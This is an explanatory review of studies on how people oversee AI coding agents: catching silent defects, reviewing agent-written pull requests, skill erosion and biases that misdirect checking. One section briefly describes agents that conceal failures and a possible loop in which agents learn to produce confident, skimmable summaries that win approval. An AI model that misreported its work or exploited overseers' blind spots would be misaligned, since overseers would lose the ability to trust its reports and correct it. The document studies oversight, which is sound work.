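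## Do people catch errors in work an agent has finished?

Someone who reviews finished work can see and test the whole result, which a permission prompt doesn't allow. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well programmers do this. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks of the kind a gym's booking system might need, such as adding up members' bills or removing duplicate names from a waiting list. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function, which the participant could read, edit, run on their own inputs or ask the agent about.

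Each function had to pass a set of automatic tests before participants could submit it. The researchers warned them that these tests covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks and contained a silent defect in another third. In the rest, it contained an obvious error that made the tests fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw their results, and then did three more.

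Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, they were nearly as confident after missing a defect (4.12 on average) as after fixing one (4.30).

One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort. Nobody was going to use the code, so that is a fair reason to check less. But someone who knowingly skips a check should also be less sure of the result, and most of the people who missed defects were not less sure. They seem to have believed the code they handed in worked.

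### A check that cannot reveal the error

One task was to write a function that calculates what each gym member owes. Approved charges count towards the total, cancelled charges don't, and refunds reduce it. The agent's faulty version ignored refunds, as if they were cancelled charges. The table uses made-up amounts to show what three possible tests would reveal.

| Test input | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
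|---|---|---|
| $40 approved charge | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved charge and $25 cancelled charge | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved charge and $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

A test can reveal a defect only if correct code and faulty code give different results on it. Testing a cancelled charge is sensible, because the agent might well have mishandled cancellations, but a programmer could repeat that test a hundred times with different amounts and never discover that refunds were wrong. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or telling the agent to "check" its code, might not expose the problem either. The test with a refund exposes it, provided the programmer notices that the total should be zero. Reading the code can also work, if the reader checks how it handles refunds.

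Participants did best on this task, fixing the defect in 9 of 12 cases. They did worst on a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room, where only 1 of 12 succeeded. The faulty code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one that ended at 10:00 and another that began at 10:00. It gave the right answer for two classes that clearly overlapped and for two that were an hour apart, so to find the defect, a participant had to think of classes that touched exactly.

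### Where the 71 cases went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test runs and edits to trace how close they came to fixing the defect in each of the 71 cases. In 65 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. In 40, they checked something relevant to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised it in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without this kind of targeted check. The table sorts the cases by how they ended.

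| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory tests alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

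Some of these classifications are a matter of judgement. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the material on participants' strategies and agreed with the first 75% of the time. But the general pattern would hold even if many cases were reclassified, because only 6 of the 43 misses came from people who made no extra check. In 28 others, people checked further, but none of their checks could have exposed the defect.

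If everyone whose checks revealed a defect had understood the problem and repaired the code, participants would have fixed 37 of the 71 defects (52%). The other 34 would still have got through, because nobody had run a test or read a line that showed the problem. Most of the defects that got through therefore did so because of what people chose to check.

### Too little checking, or the wrong checks?

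Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Finding the defect added work, because the programmer then had to repair the code and test it again. The researchers didn't separate the time spent looking from the time spent fixing, so it is hard to say how much of the five-minute difference was extra checking, or whether those who missed the defect checked too little.

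Other comparisons suggest that what participants checked mattered more than how much they checked. They spent longer on the class-merging task (8.7 minutes on average) than on the refund task (6.1 minutes), yet fixed far fewer defects. Between the first and second rounds, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while the share of cases with any extra checking stayed at about 92%. Their checks concerned the task's requirements more often in the second round, though that increase could be due to chance. They also got better at recognising a defect when they saw evidence that revealed it, doing so in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

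The improvement may come partly from practice and partly from suspicion. One participant expected to pass all three tasks in the first round but failed one, and concluded that there "might be a trap". Few people who oversee agents at work get such prompt and reliable feedback.

Effort probably played some part. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves as more thorough on the one they fixed, by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. But they gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough. Another sign of effort was time spent without typing, which made up 62% of the task when participants fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading and thinking during that time, which a log of only clicks and keystrokes would not show.

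Lijo's formula for the best checking time doesn't account for the difference between the amount and the quality of checking, because it treats every minute as a chance to find the error. When a check can't expose the error, spending longer on it doesn't help. An overseer who reruns the supplied example for ten minutes spends too much time on one check and too little on others. The total time might be about right, and choosing better checks would raise the catch rate without adding to it.

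Whether these programmers should also have spent more time checking depends on how common silent defects are. If they would catch every silent defect with five more minutes per task and none without, the extra checking takes 15 minutes per defect caught when one task in three has a silent defect, as in the experiment. That time is worthwhile if a missed defect wastes more than 15 minutes beyond the time needed to repair it, as most billing errors do. If only one task in a hundred has a silent defect, the threshold rises to more than eight hours, and many programmers could reasonably skip the extra checking.

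### After a visible failure

In interviews before the experiment, several regular AI users said that an obvious failure made them pay attention again. The experiment gives some support for this, but suggests that the effect may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

Those 11 cases come from only six people, and the 24 cases come from 12. The groups also did partly different tasks, which varied greatly in difficulty, though the difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for this. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 20.

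If a visible failure made people more careful only briefly, they should then have returned to their usual standard. People who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed about 39%, which would be about four cases in 11. The six people did much worse. Perhaps a correct result right after a failure makes people more relaxed than they were to begin with, or perhaps these six were unlucky or less skilled. An experiment with many more people that varied the number of correct tasks after a failure could distinguish these explanations.

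### Does taking part in the work help?

If people are poor at judging a finished result, it might help to involve them while the agent is planning and acting. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant handled six everyday tasks in a simulation, including a currency exchange, an alarm and a trip to Japan. For each task, it wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The original plan was good in three tasks and flawed in the other three.

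The table shows how often the assistant ended up with a correct result in three of the tasks and on average over all six.

| Task | No involvement | Could edit the plan | Could change actions | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Alarm (good plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan, poor execution) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
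| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it always left one transaction out. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but few did. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who saw each action could compare the itinerary with the request, and their results improved significantly, though more than three-quarters of them still ended up with the wrong trip.

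Editing lowered the average quality of all three plans that were already good, and in the alarm task it made correct results significantly less common. These harmful edits count as false blocks. Over the six tasks, the benefits and harms of editing roughly cancelled out, and the differences between the averages in the table could be due to chance.

Involvement didn't improve people's judgement of the plans either. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result, and compared their answers with the plan's actual quality. In every group, participants were right about half the time, no better than someone who trusted all six original plans. They mostly trusted whatever plan they saw. Depending on the task and group, 75% to 97% of answers were right for the good plans, but only 3% to 27% were right for the flawed ones. One participant wrote that they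 had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

People who took part in the work also found it more demanding and felt less confident. Those who could both edit plans and change actions took longer than the planned thirty minutes, so the researchers paid them for ten more. The rate of correct results was two percentage points higher than with no involvement, which may not be a real gain. Judged by whether the benefit justified the time and effort, involving people in everything was too much for these tasks, even though they missed many errors. They would have done better to leave the alarm task to the agent and check the itinerary carefully.

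GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than the models behind agents in 2026, so the success rates are out of date. The harm from unnecessary edits may matter more now, because when an agent usually plans well, its user has fewer flaws to fix and is more likely to make a good plan worse. Participants who noticed a flaw in the plan during execution couldn't go back and change it, a restriction that real products need not have. They also had little reason to study a plan closely, because the bonus was only five pence for each good plan or correct result.

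### Shortcuts that experienced developers use

Most of the 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues were using agents on their employers' software, so they had reason to care about the results. The researchers count planning with the agent as a fourth kind of oversight, alongside setting limits, monitoring and reviewing. The developers put much of their effort into planning because it made the later review easier. They sometimes wrote the most important lines themselves to show the agent which approach they wanted.

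Developers still found the code hard to review, partly because they hadn't written it. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out where to change a font size. An agent that fixes one problem may also change code elsewhere, so a careful developer has to review everything again after each fix.

To cope with this, the developers relied on shortcuts. They trusted passing tests, trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well, assumed it had followed its plan, and skimmed its output and summary for anything odd. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when the answers were similar.

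Each of these shortcuts could miss the refund defect. A plan might include the step "process refunds" even though the code ignores them. The defect passes the tests by design, and a quick look at the function's name and inputs would show nothing wrong. Two agents might misread the instructions in the same way. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* used similar shortcuts. One asked the agent to write tests and then ran them. This can be useful, but an agent that has misunderstood refunds may build the same mistake into its tests.

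The shortcuts may still be reasonable. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe them as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anybody can read. The interviews can't show how many errors got through or how much time the shortcuts saved, so they can't settle whether the developers checked too little. They do suggest where a little extra effort might help most. One developer argued that people should review the tests very carefully and then ignore the code. Reviewing the tests is quicker than repeatedly reading the code, and the developer can reuse them. But this only works if somebody thinks of every requirement, including the refund, and the tests cover it.

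### What happens to agents' code at work

Developers usually submit changes to shared software as pull requests, which colleagues can review before merging them into the main version. Many reviewers say they are stricter with agents' work. In a survey of 239 practitioners reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human ones. Some 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts at the end of a review, compared with 19% for a human-written change.

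Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as the work of a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. This fits the idea that reviewers have trouble finding errors even when they don't particularly trust the author.

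*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. About 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% showed some human participation. The true share with human review is probably higher, because a person can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

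In projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. The low overall figure therefore seems to have more to do with the projects than with reviewers ignoring agents in particular. However, about 26% of people's comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2% on human code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) also found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code. The extra rounds may reflect closer scrutiny, or just more attempts to get the agent to do what the reviewers wanted.

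Reviewers can come under pressure when agents write code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal about ten months later. By then, it labelled around 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

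Yet the share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, and so did later fixes. The company may have been reviewing too much and lost little by cutting back, or the automated reviewers may have made up for the lost human attention. Defects may also take months to surface, and these measures count only the ones that somebody noticed. A billing function that ignores refunds could stay in use for a long time before a customer complained. With twice as many changes, a flat rate still means about twice as many failures to deal with.

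Studies across many projects give mixed results too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged pull requests from agents needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for those written by people, or about one extra fix for every 60 pull requests. At the time of merging, pull requests that later needed a fix differed little from the rest in size and other visible information, so a reviewer would have had to read the code to tell them apart. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people, and undid changes by another agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often as changes by people. The rates for three other agents didn't differ clearly from the rate for people.

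These figures compare code that reached the main version, after whatever review it received, so they don't measure how many defects reviewers caught. Agents may also get easier jobs than people do. Still, the figures are evidence against the view that light review of agents' code must be letting through many errors. If Devin's changes really do fail more than twice as often as Codex's, applying the same scrutiny to all agents would probably be wasteful.

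### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it requires?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem will get worse, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice at the job, so they are least prepared when the machine fails and they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is true of AI agents, because people who hand work to them have fewer occasions to look for evidence, question a result or build up knowledge of the subject, all of which they need to do to notice an agent's errors.

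The argument depends on skill affecting oversight, and *Looks Fine to Me* supports this. Participants who called themselves advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. The groups at either end were small, with seven and six people, but the trend is what one would expect, since somebody who can't follow the code has to judge it by other signs.

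Evidence that using agents destroys this skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of lost skills and reduced critical thinking among long-term AI users, as well as developers' accounts of struggling to stay attentive. They also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. But writing an essay is a different task from checking an agent's work, and weaker connectivity during an easier task doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost an ability. Mitchell and colleagues also draw on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, including Passi, which show developers taking shortcuts at one point in time. That doesn't establish that the developers used to be better at checking.

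A direct test would follow overseers for months and measure whether they catch a smaller share of errors as they use agents more. Mitchell and colleagues don't describe such a study. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects, so there was no sign that using agents weakens this skill. But the experiment had 36 people and no record of their earlier skill, so a decline could easily have gone undetected. Participants improved between rounds, which shows that overseers can also get better with practice, at least over an hour or so and when somebody tells them what they missed.

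Besides lost skills, Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on feedback from users, and tired or inattentive users may approve work because it looks good. If training counts those approvals as success, agents could learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intended it. Users would then be even less likely to review the work carefully, and their next approvals would be even less reliable. The paper supports the loop's parts with evidence that people prefer flattering chatbots and that agents sometimes conceal failures, but it doesn't show that the whole loop is operating.

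They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, which requires keeping track of a changing situation. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. That may be right, but rapid improvement could also leave fewer errors to catch. The overall outcome depends on whether agents' error rate falls enough to offset the decline in overseers' catch rate. If an agent's error rate drops from 10% to 2% while its overseer's catch rate drops from 60% to 20%, the share of work with a missed error still falls, from 4% to 1.6%. The danger is greatest where the remaining errors are rare but very harmful, since the overseer would be out of practice at catching the errors that matter most.

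The feedback loop also depends on what developers choose to reward. Training a system on whether users approved its code can reward persuasive summaries much more than training it on whether the code was still working a month later.

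## Which biases decide where checking effort goes?

Nobody can check everything a busy agent does, so overseers must choose what to look at and how closely. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* often chose badly, though nearly all of them checked something. Such choices may depend on how well the agent performed at first, how rare and how noticeable its errors are, how much effort a correction takes, and what the overseer thinks of AI.

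### Does a good start make people careless?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people online. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the person had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could decide which ones would be wrong. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everybody then reviewed the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

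Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong made no meaningful difference to how many errors people missed or how many needless corrections they made. Needless corrections were slightly more common after three wrong suggestions, but the difference was so small that it may be due to chance. Each group had roughly 1,400 people, so a large average effect would have been obvious.

A brief effect could have gone unnoticed, though. More than half of the later suggestions were wrong, so people who began with a good impression soon had reason to drop it. The software didn't record the order in which each person saw the tables, so the researchers couldn't examine the fourth suggestion separately. Participants also seem to have had no feedback, in which case anyone who missed the early errors would have thought the AI was doing well.

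In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found that early experience did matter. They gave 110 students a system that searched cooking videos for particular actions and ingredients. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as one that allowed carrots to be cut only on rectangular boards. The system recognised some things well, including carrots, and others badly, including pineapples. About half of the students began with four rules that drew on its strengths, and the rest began with four that exposed its weaknesses. By the end, everyone had worked through the same rules.

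Students who saw the system's strengths first gave more wrong answers about the rules. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but afterwards underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at. Both effects were modest, and the order accounted for roughly 6% of the variation between students. Showing students explanations of the system's answers didn't remove either effect.

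### Learning or anchoring?

Nourani and colleagues attribute these results to anchoring, which means relying too heavily on the first information one gets. But changing one's opinion of an agent after its first few outputs can be sensible. A short calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence, helps to distinguish anchoring from sensible updating.

Suppose one overseer has no firm opinion of an agent, as if they had seen it produce one right output and one wrong one. Another expects it to be reliable, as if they had seen 19 right outputs and one wrong one. If the agent's error rate is constant, each overseer should estimate it by adding the new outputs to this imaginary record and calculating the share that are wrong.

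| Outputs seen | Estimated error rate with no firm opinion | Estimated error rate when expecting a reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% |
| Three right | 20% | 4% |
| Three wrong | 80% | 17% |
| Three right, then three wrong | 50% | 15% |
| Three wrong, then three right | 50% | 15% |

Two overseers review the same six outputs, three right and three wrong, but one sees the right ones first and the other sees the wrong ones first. After three outputs, the first overseer should expect far fewer errors than the second, and checking less at that point is learning. After all six, both have seen the same evidence, so the order should no longer matter. If the first overseer still expects fewer errors because the right outputs came first, that overseer is anchoring.

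By this standard, the extra wrong answers in the kitchen experiment don't prove anchoring. Students who began with the system's strengths had already seen it do well on four rules when they reached its weaknesses, so they had some reason to relax just when it became unreliable. The estimates students gave afterwards are better evidence, because by then everyone had worked through the same rules. But students chose their own searches, so they may have seen slightly different results.

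In the emissions experiment, the two groups saw different evidence, so it would have been reasonable for them to behave somewhat differently later. After all ten suggestions, someone with no firm opinion should put the error rate at 42% if the first three were right and 67% if they were wrong. Beck and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the first three suggestions didn't influence people's later behaviour. People may already have had strong beliefs about AI, or they may have judged each figure separately.

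When people do get feedback, they often give recent results too much weight for anchoring to explain. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with the help of automated advice. After each ship, students learned whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that the next advice would be. The researchers compared several models of how people might learn, including one with the rule

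new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest result − old estimate),

where the result is 1 for right advice and 0 for wrong advice, and α (alpha) sets how fast people learn. The model that fitted best overall used a slow version of this rule, with α around 0.02, and switched to a fast one, with α often around 0.35, after a surprising result. If a student thinks the advice is 80% reliable and it then turns out wrong, the slow rule lowers the estimate to 78% and the fast one lowers it to 52%. Under the fast rule, a result loses about a third of its influence each time a new one arrives, so a first impression soon fades.

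Among students whose answers clearly favoured one model, a Bayesian model that gave all past results equal weight was the best fit for at most 9% in any condition. In most conditions the reliability of the advice changed without warning, so recent results were a better guide than old ones and it was reasonable to give them more weight. Recent results would also be a better guide to an agent whose vendor keeps updating it. However, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports that its participants' trust depended on the automation's initial reliability and didn't follow later changes.

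Some researchers also use "anchoring" for sticking too closely to an AI's suggestion in the case at hand. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), participants learned that a model was 85% accurate and saw it perform that well in training, but in the test it was right only 58.3% of the time. Anyone who followed it was guessing reasonably from misleading information, so it is fair to ask whether the term fits, as Collins does in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that people gave the AI's predictions more weight under time pressure. This could be sensible too, because people in a hurry have less reason to trust their own judgement. More worryingly, the predictions pulled people's judgements towards them whether or not the system was accurate.

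### The first failure of a reliable agent

One wrong output is much stronger evidence about a reliable agent than one right output. For the overseer in the table who expects an error rate of 5%, a right output lowers the estimate only to 4.8%, but a wrong one raises it to 9.5%. It then takes 19 right outputs in a row to bring the estimate back to 5%. So it may be reasonable for an overseer to lose trust sharply after a first failure and regain it slowly.

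Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied how a first failure affects checking. They gave 88 engineering students the same kind of life-support simulation that Bahner and colleagues had used, with an aid that diagnosed faults. The students knew that the aid wasn't perfect, and the researchers had told them to verify every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All of them then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one.

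Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, 9 (20%) followed its wrong advice at the end, compared with 2 of the 44 (5%) who had seen an early failure. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others. The trust of students who had seen an early failure recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, close to the 19 in the calculation, but they kept checking at the higher rate afterwards.

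This persistence doesn't look like over-monitoring. The students whose aid failed early didn't take significantly longer to decide than the others, so the extra checks seem to have used little time. The checks also probably helped when the aid failed again.

It is unclear whether a long run of success makes people careless. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong advice after 5 correct diagnoses, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. These numbers are too small to rule out an effect. *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* found that more people caught a single failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten, though not in every version of the task. Either growing trust or tiredness could explain that difference.

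An early failure had a lasting effect on students in the life-support simulation, whereas a visible failure in *Looks Fine to Me* seemed to make programmers more alert only briefly. If the difference is real, warnings may explain it. The wrong diagnosis in the simulation came without a warning, so students learned that they had to look for themselves. The programmers had been alerted by a failed test and may have expected a test to catch the next error too.

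An early failure isn't always helpful. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), which had people examine an AI system's mistakes before relying on it, warns that showing users the system's weaknesses may lead them to rely on it too little. *How Can I Trust You?* cites one earlier study that found late failures damage trust more than early ones, and another that found the opposite.

### Learning from experience that errors never happen

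When an agent is reliable, most of an overseer's checks find nothing. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, studied how this kind of experience affects decisions. In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble lost 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss was slightly better. The certain loss is like the time spent on a check, and the gamble is like skipping the check.

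Half of the students read a description of the options. The others saw only two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it did, before making one choice that counted. Of those who read the description, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. "Click or Skip" found a similar neglect of rare losses when people made the same choice many times.

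Part of the explanation is that students typically pressed each button about seven times, and a 10% event has a 48% chance of not happening in seven tries. Across the experiment's six problems, 78% of students who learned by pressing buttons saw the rare event less often than its probability implies.

An overseer may see far more than seven outputs, but an agent's errors can also be far rarer than one in ten. If an agent errs 0.5% of the time, 61% of overseers will see no errors in their first 100 outputs, even if they check perfectly. They may conclude that checking is pointless. The other 39% will see at least one error in 100 outputs, which is at least twice the true rate. Small samples therefore lead most overseers to check too little and some to check too much.

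Researchers have debated whether people neglect rare events only because they have seen small samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, trace this sampling error explanation to Fox and Hadar (2006), but argue that people also give rare events too little weight in their decisions. An accurate record of the agent's past errors should largely solve the problem if Fox and Hadar are right, but it may not be enough if people also neglect rare events that they have seen.

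Reading about a rare event can push people the other way, because they then tend to choose as though it were more likely than it is. Somebody who has just read about an agent deleting a company's files may therefore check every command for a while, then gradually stop as nothing goes wrong.

### Why searchers miss rare targets

Rarity also makes people more likely to miss things when they do look for them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in cluttered images, somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

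The low-prevalence effect also seems to occur in experts. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Karla Evans and colleagues in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set of scans where it was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

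Wolfe and colleagues thought that searchers who rarely find anything start to give up too soon. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a different explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They had 20 young adults search groups of pictures for a tool, such as a hammer, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of displays with a tool | Tools missed without a correction key | Tools missed with a correction key |
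|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Participants who could correct their answers missed far fewer of the rare tools. They had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. A user who approves a permission prompt by reflex and regrets it a second later makes the same kind of mistake. But participants in this experiment answered within three seconds on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubt that hasty key presses explain many missed cancers.

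Other researchers still see incomplete searches as a major cause of missed targets. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked directly at the area around the cancer in more than a third of the cases they missed. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, which used moving displays, instead attributes misses to how closely an item has to resemble the target before it gets attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and concluded that they missed rare targets mostly because their minds had wandered.

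Several of these causes may operate together, but they don't all have the same remedy. Looking longer helps overseers who stop checking too soon and does little for those who aren't paying attention to what they see. In the life-support experiment, 5 of the 11 students who followed the aid's wrong advice at the end had opened every reading they needed. Four of those five couldn't correctly recall what the readings had shown.

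Missing more targets when they are rare can be reasonable. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually raise fewer false alarms as well as finding fewer targets, which suggests that they want stronger evidence before reporting one. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of faulty outputs and 5% of correct ones. If half of all outputs are faulty, an output with the sign is 94% likely to be faulty. If only one in 100 is faulty, the figure drops to 14%, and rejecting the output is worthwhile only if missing an error does more than about six times as much harm as blocking a correct output. A missed cancer may well do that much more harm than a false alarm. A screener who dismisses a faint sign of cancer as readily as a faint sign of something trivial is making a mistake, however rare cancer is.

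People can also pay less attention to some kinds of error because they are rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of this gap may be because players had less practice at recognising the rarest items. Still, an overseer who reliably catches an agent's everyday mistakes may be much worse at catching unusual ones, and their overall catch rate would hardly show it.

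### Errors that stand out

People notice some errors more easily than others, whether or not those are the ones that matter most. MITRE, a US research organisation, describes a 1968 experiment in which pilots in a simulator used an autopilot during their final approach to landing. When the autopilot stopped working, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures (18%). When it failed by making the aircraft drift slowly off course, they missed 5 of 216 (2%). A stopped autopilot is dangerous so close to the ground, but the instruments may look no different at first. Pilots missed fewer failures when a caution light came on.

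The emissions experiment shows a similar gap. People caught 82% of errors within the AI's figure, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Comparing a number with a table is quick, whereas applying the rules takes thought, so the gap may reflect difficulty as much as attention. But the errors people miss more often can also do more harm, since a total that leaves out half of a company's factories can be further from the truth than one with two digits swapped.

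The time people spent also seems to have depended more on how far through the task they were than on whether a suggestion was wrong. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones. They spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, perhaps because they were still learning the task at first.

Alarming words can draw too much attention to harmless commands. Players in the browser game blocked the harmless "rm -rf dist/" more often than the harmful "npm run analyze". A smooth style can lead people to check too little. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people mistake polished writing for reliability, and that language models present invented facts in the same confident style as true ones. If so, style doesn't help readers decide which sentences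 to check.

Passing tests are more informative, but people can draw the wrong conclusion from them. The developers who treated a pass as proof that their code was correct stopped checking it altogether. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, of which 10 have a defect that the tests will catch and 2 have a silent defect that the tests will miss. After the tests, 90 programs remain, 2 of them faulty. The total error rate has fallen from 12% to 2.2%, so a user is right to worry less overall. But the rate of silent defects has risen slightly, from 2% to 2.2%. A pass is therefore a good reason to stop checking what the tests cover, but not what they leave out.

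Conspicuous errors can also lead to too much checking. *Learning From the Slips of Others* notes that an automation error stands out more when people could easily have done the task themselves, and that conspicuous errors affect trust more. A user who sees an agent get the day of the week wrong may therefore lose trust in its code and might spend time checking code that is fine, although knowing the day may have little to do with coding ability.

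### When a correction takes effort

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to report an error. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. People who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and missed more errors, which fits the idea that they avoided the extra work.

The requirement didn't make people less accurate overall, though. They judged 68% of suggestions correctly with it and 66% without it, with no clear difference after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Fewer needless corrections offset the additional missed errors. Someone who has to enter the right figure must first find it in the table, and may discover that the AI was right. Whether the requirement is a good idea therefore depends on which mistake does more harm. The two may be about equally bad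 in a database of emissions, but a missed error is usually much worse when an agent can delete files.

This experiment measured corrections, not checks, so some people may have noticed an error and let it pass, while others may not have looked closely enough to find it. Either way, an agent that asks users to explain every refusal but lets them approve with one keypress creates the same imbalance.

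The chance of a bonus had no consistent effect on missed errors, needless corrections or accuracy. Participants earned £1.95 for the task, and half of them could win another £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. A bonus also doesn't help someone who can't tell which emissions figure the rules require, however hard they try.

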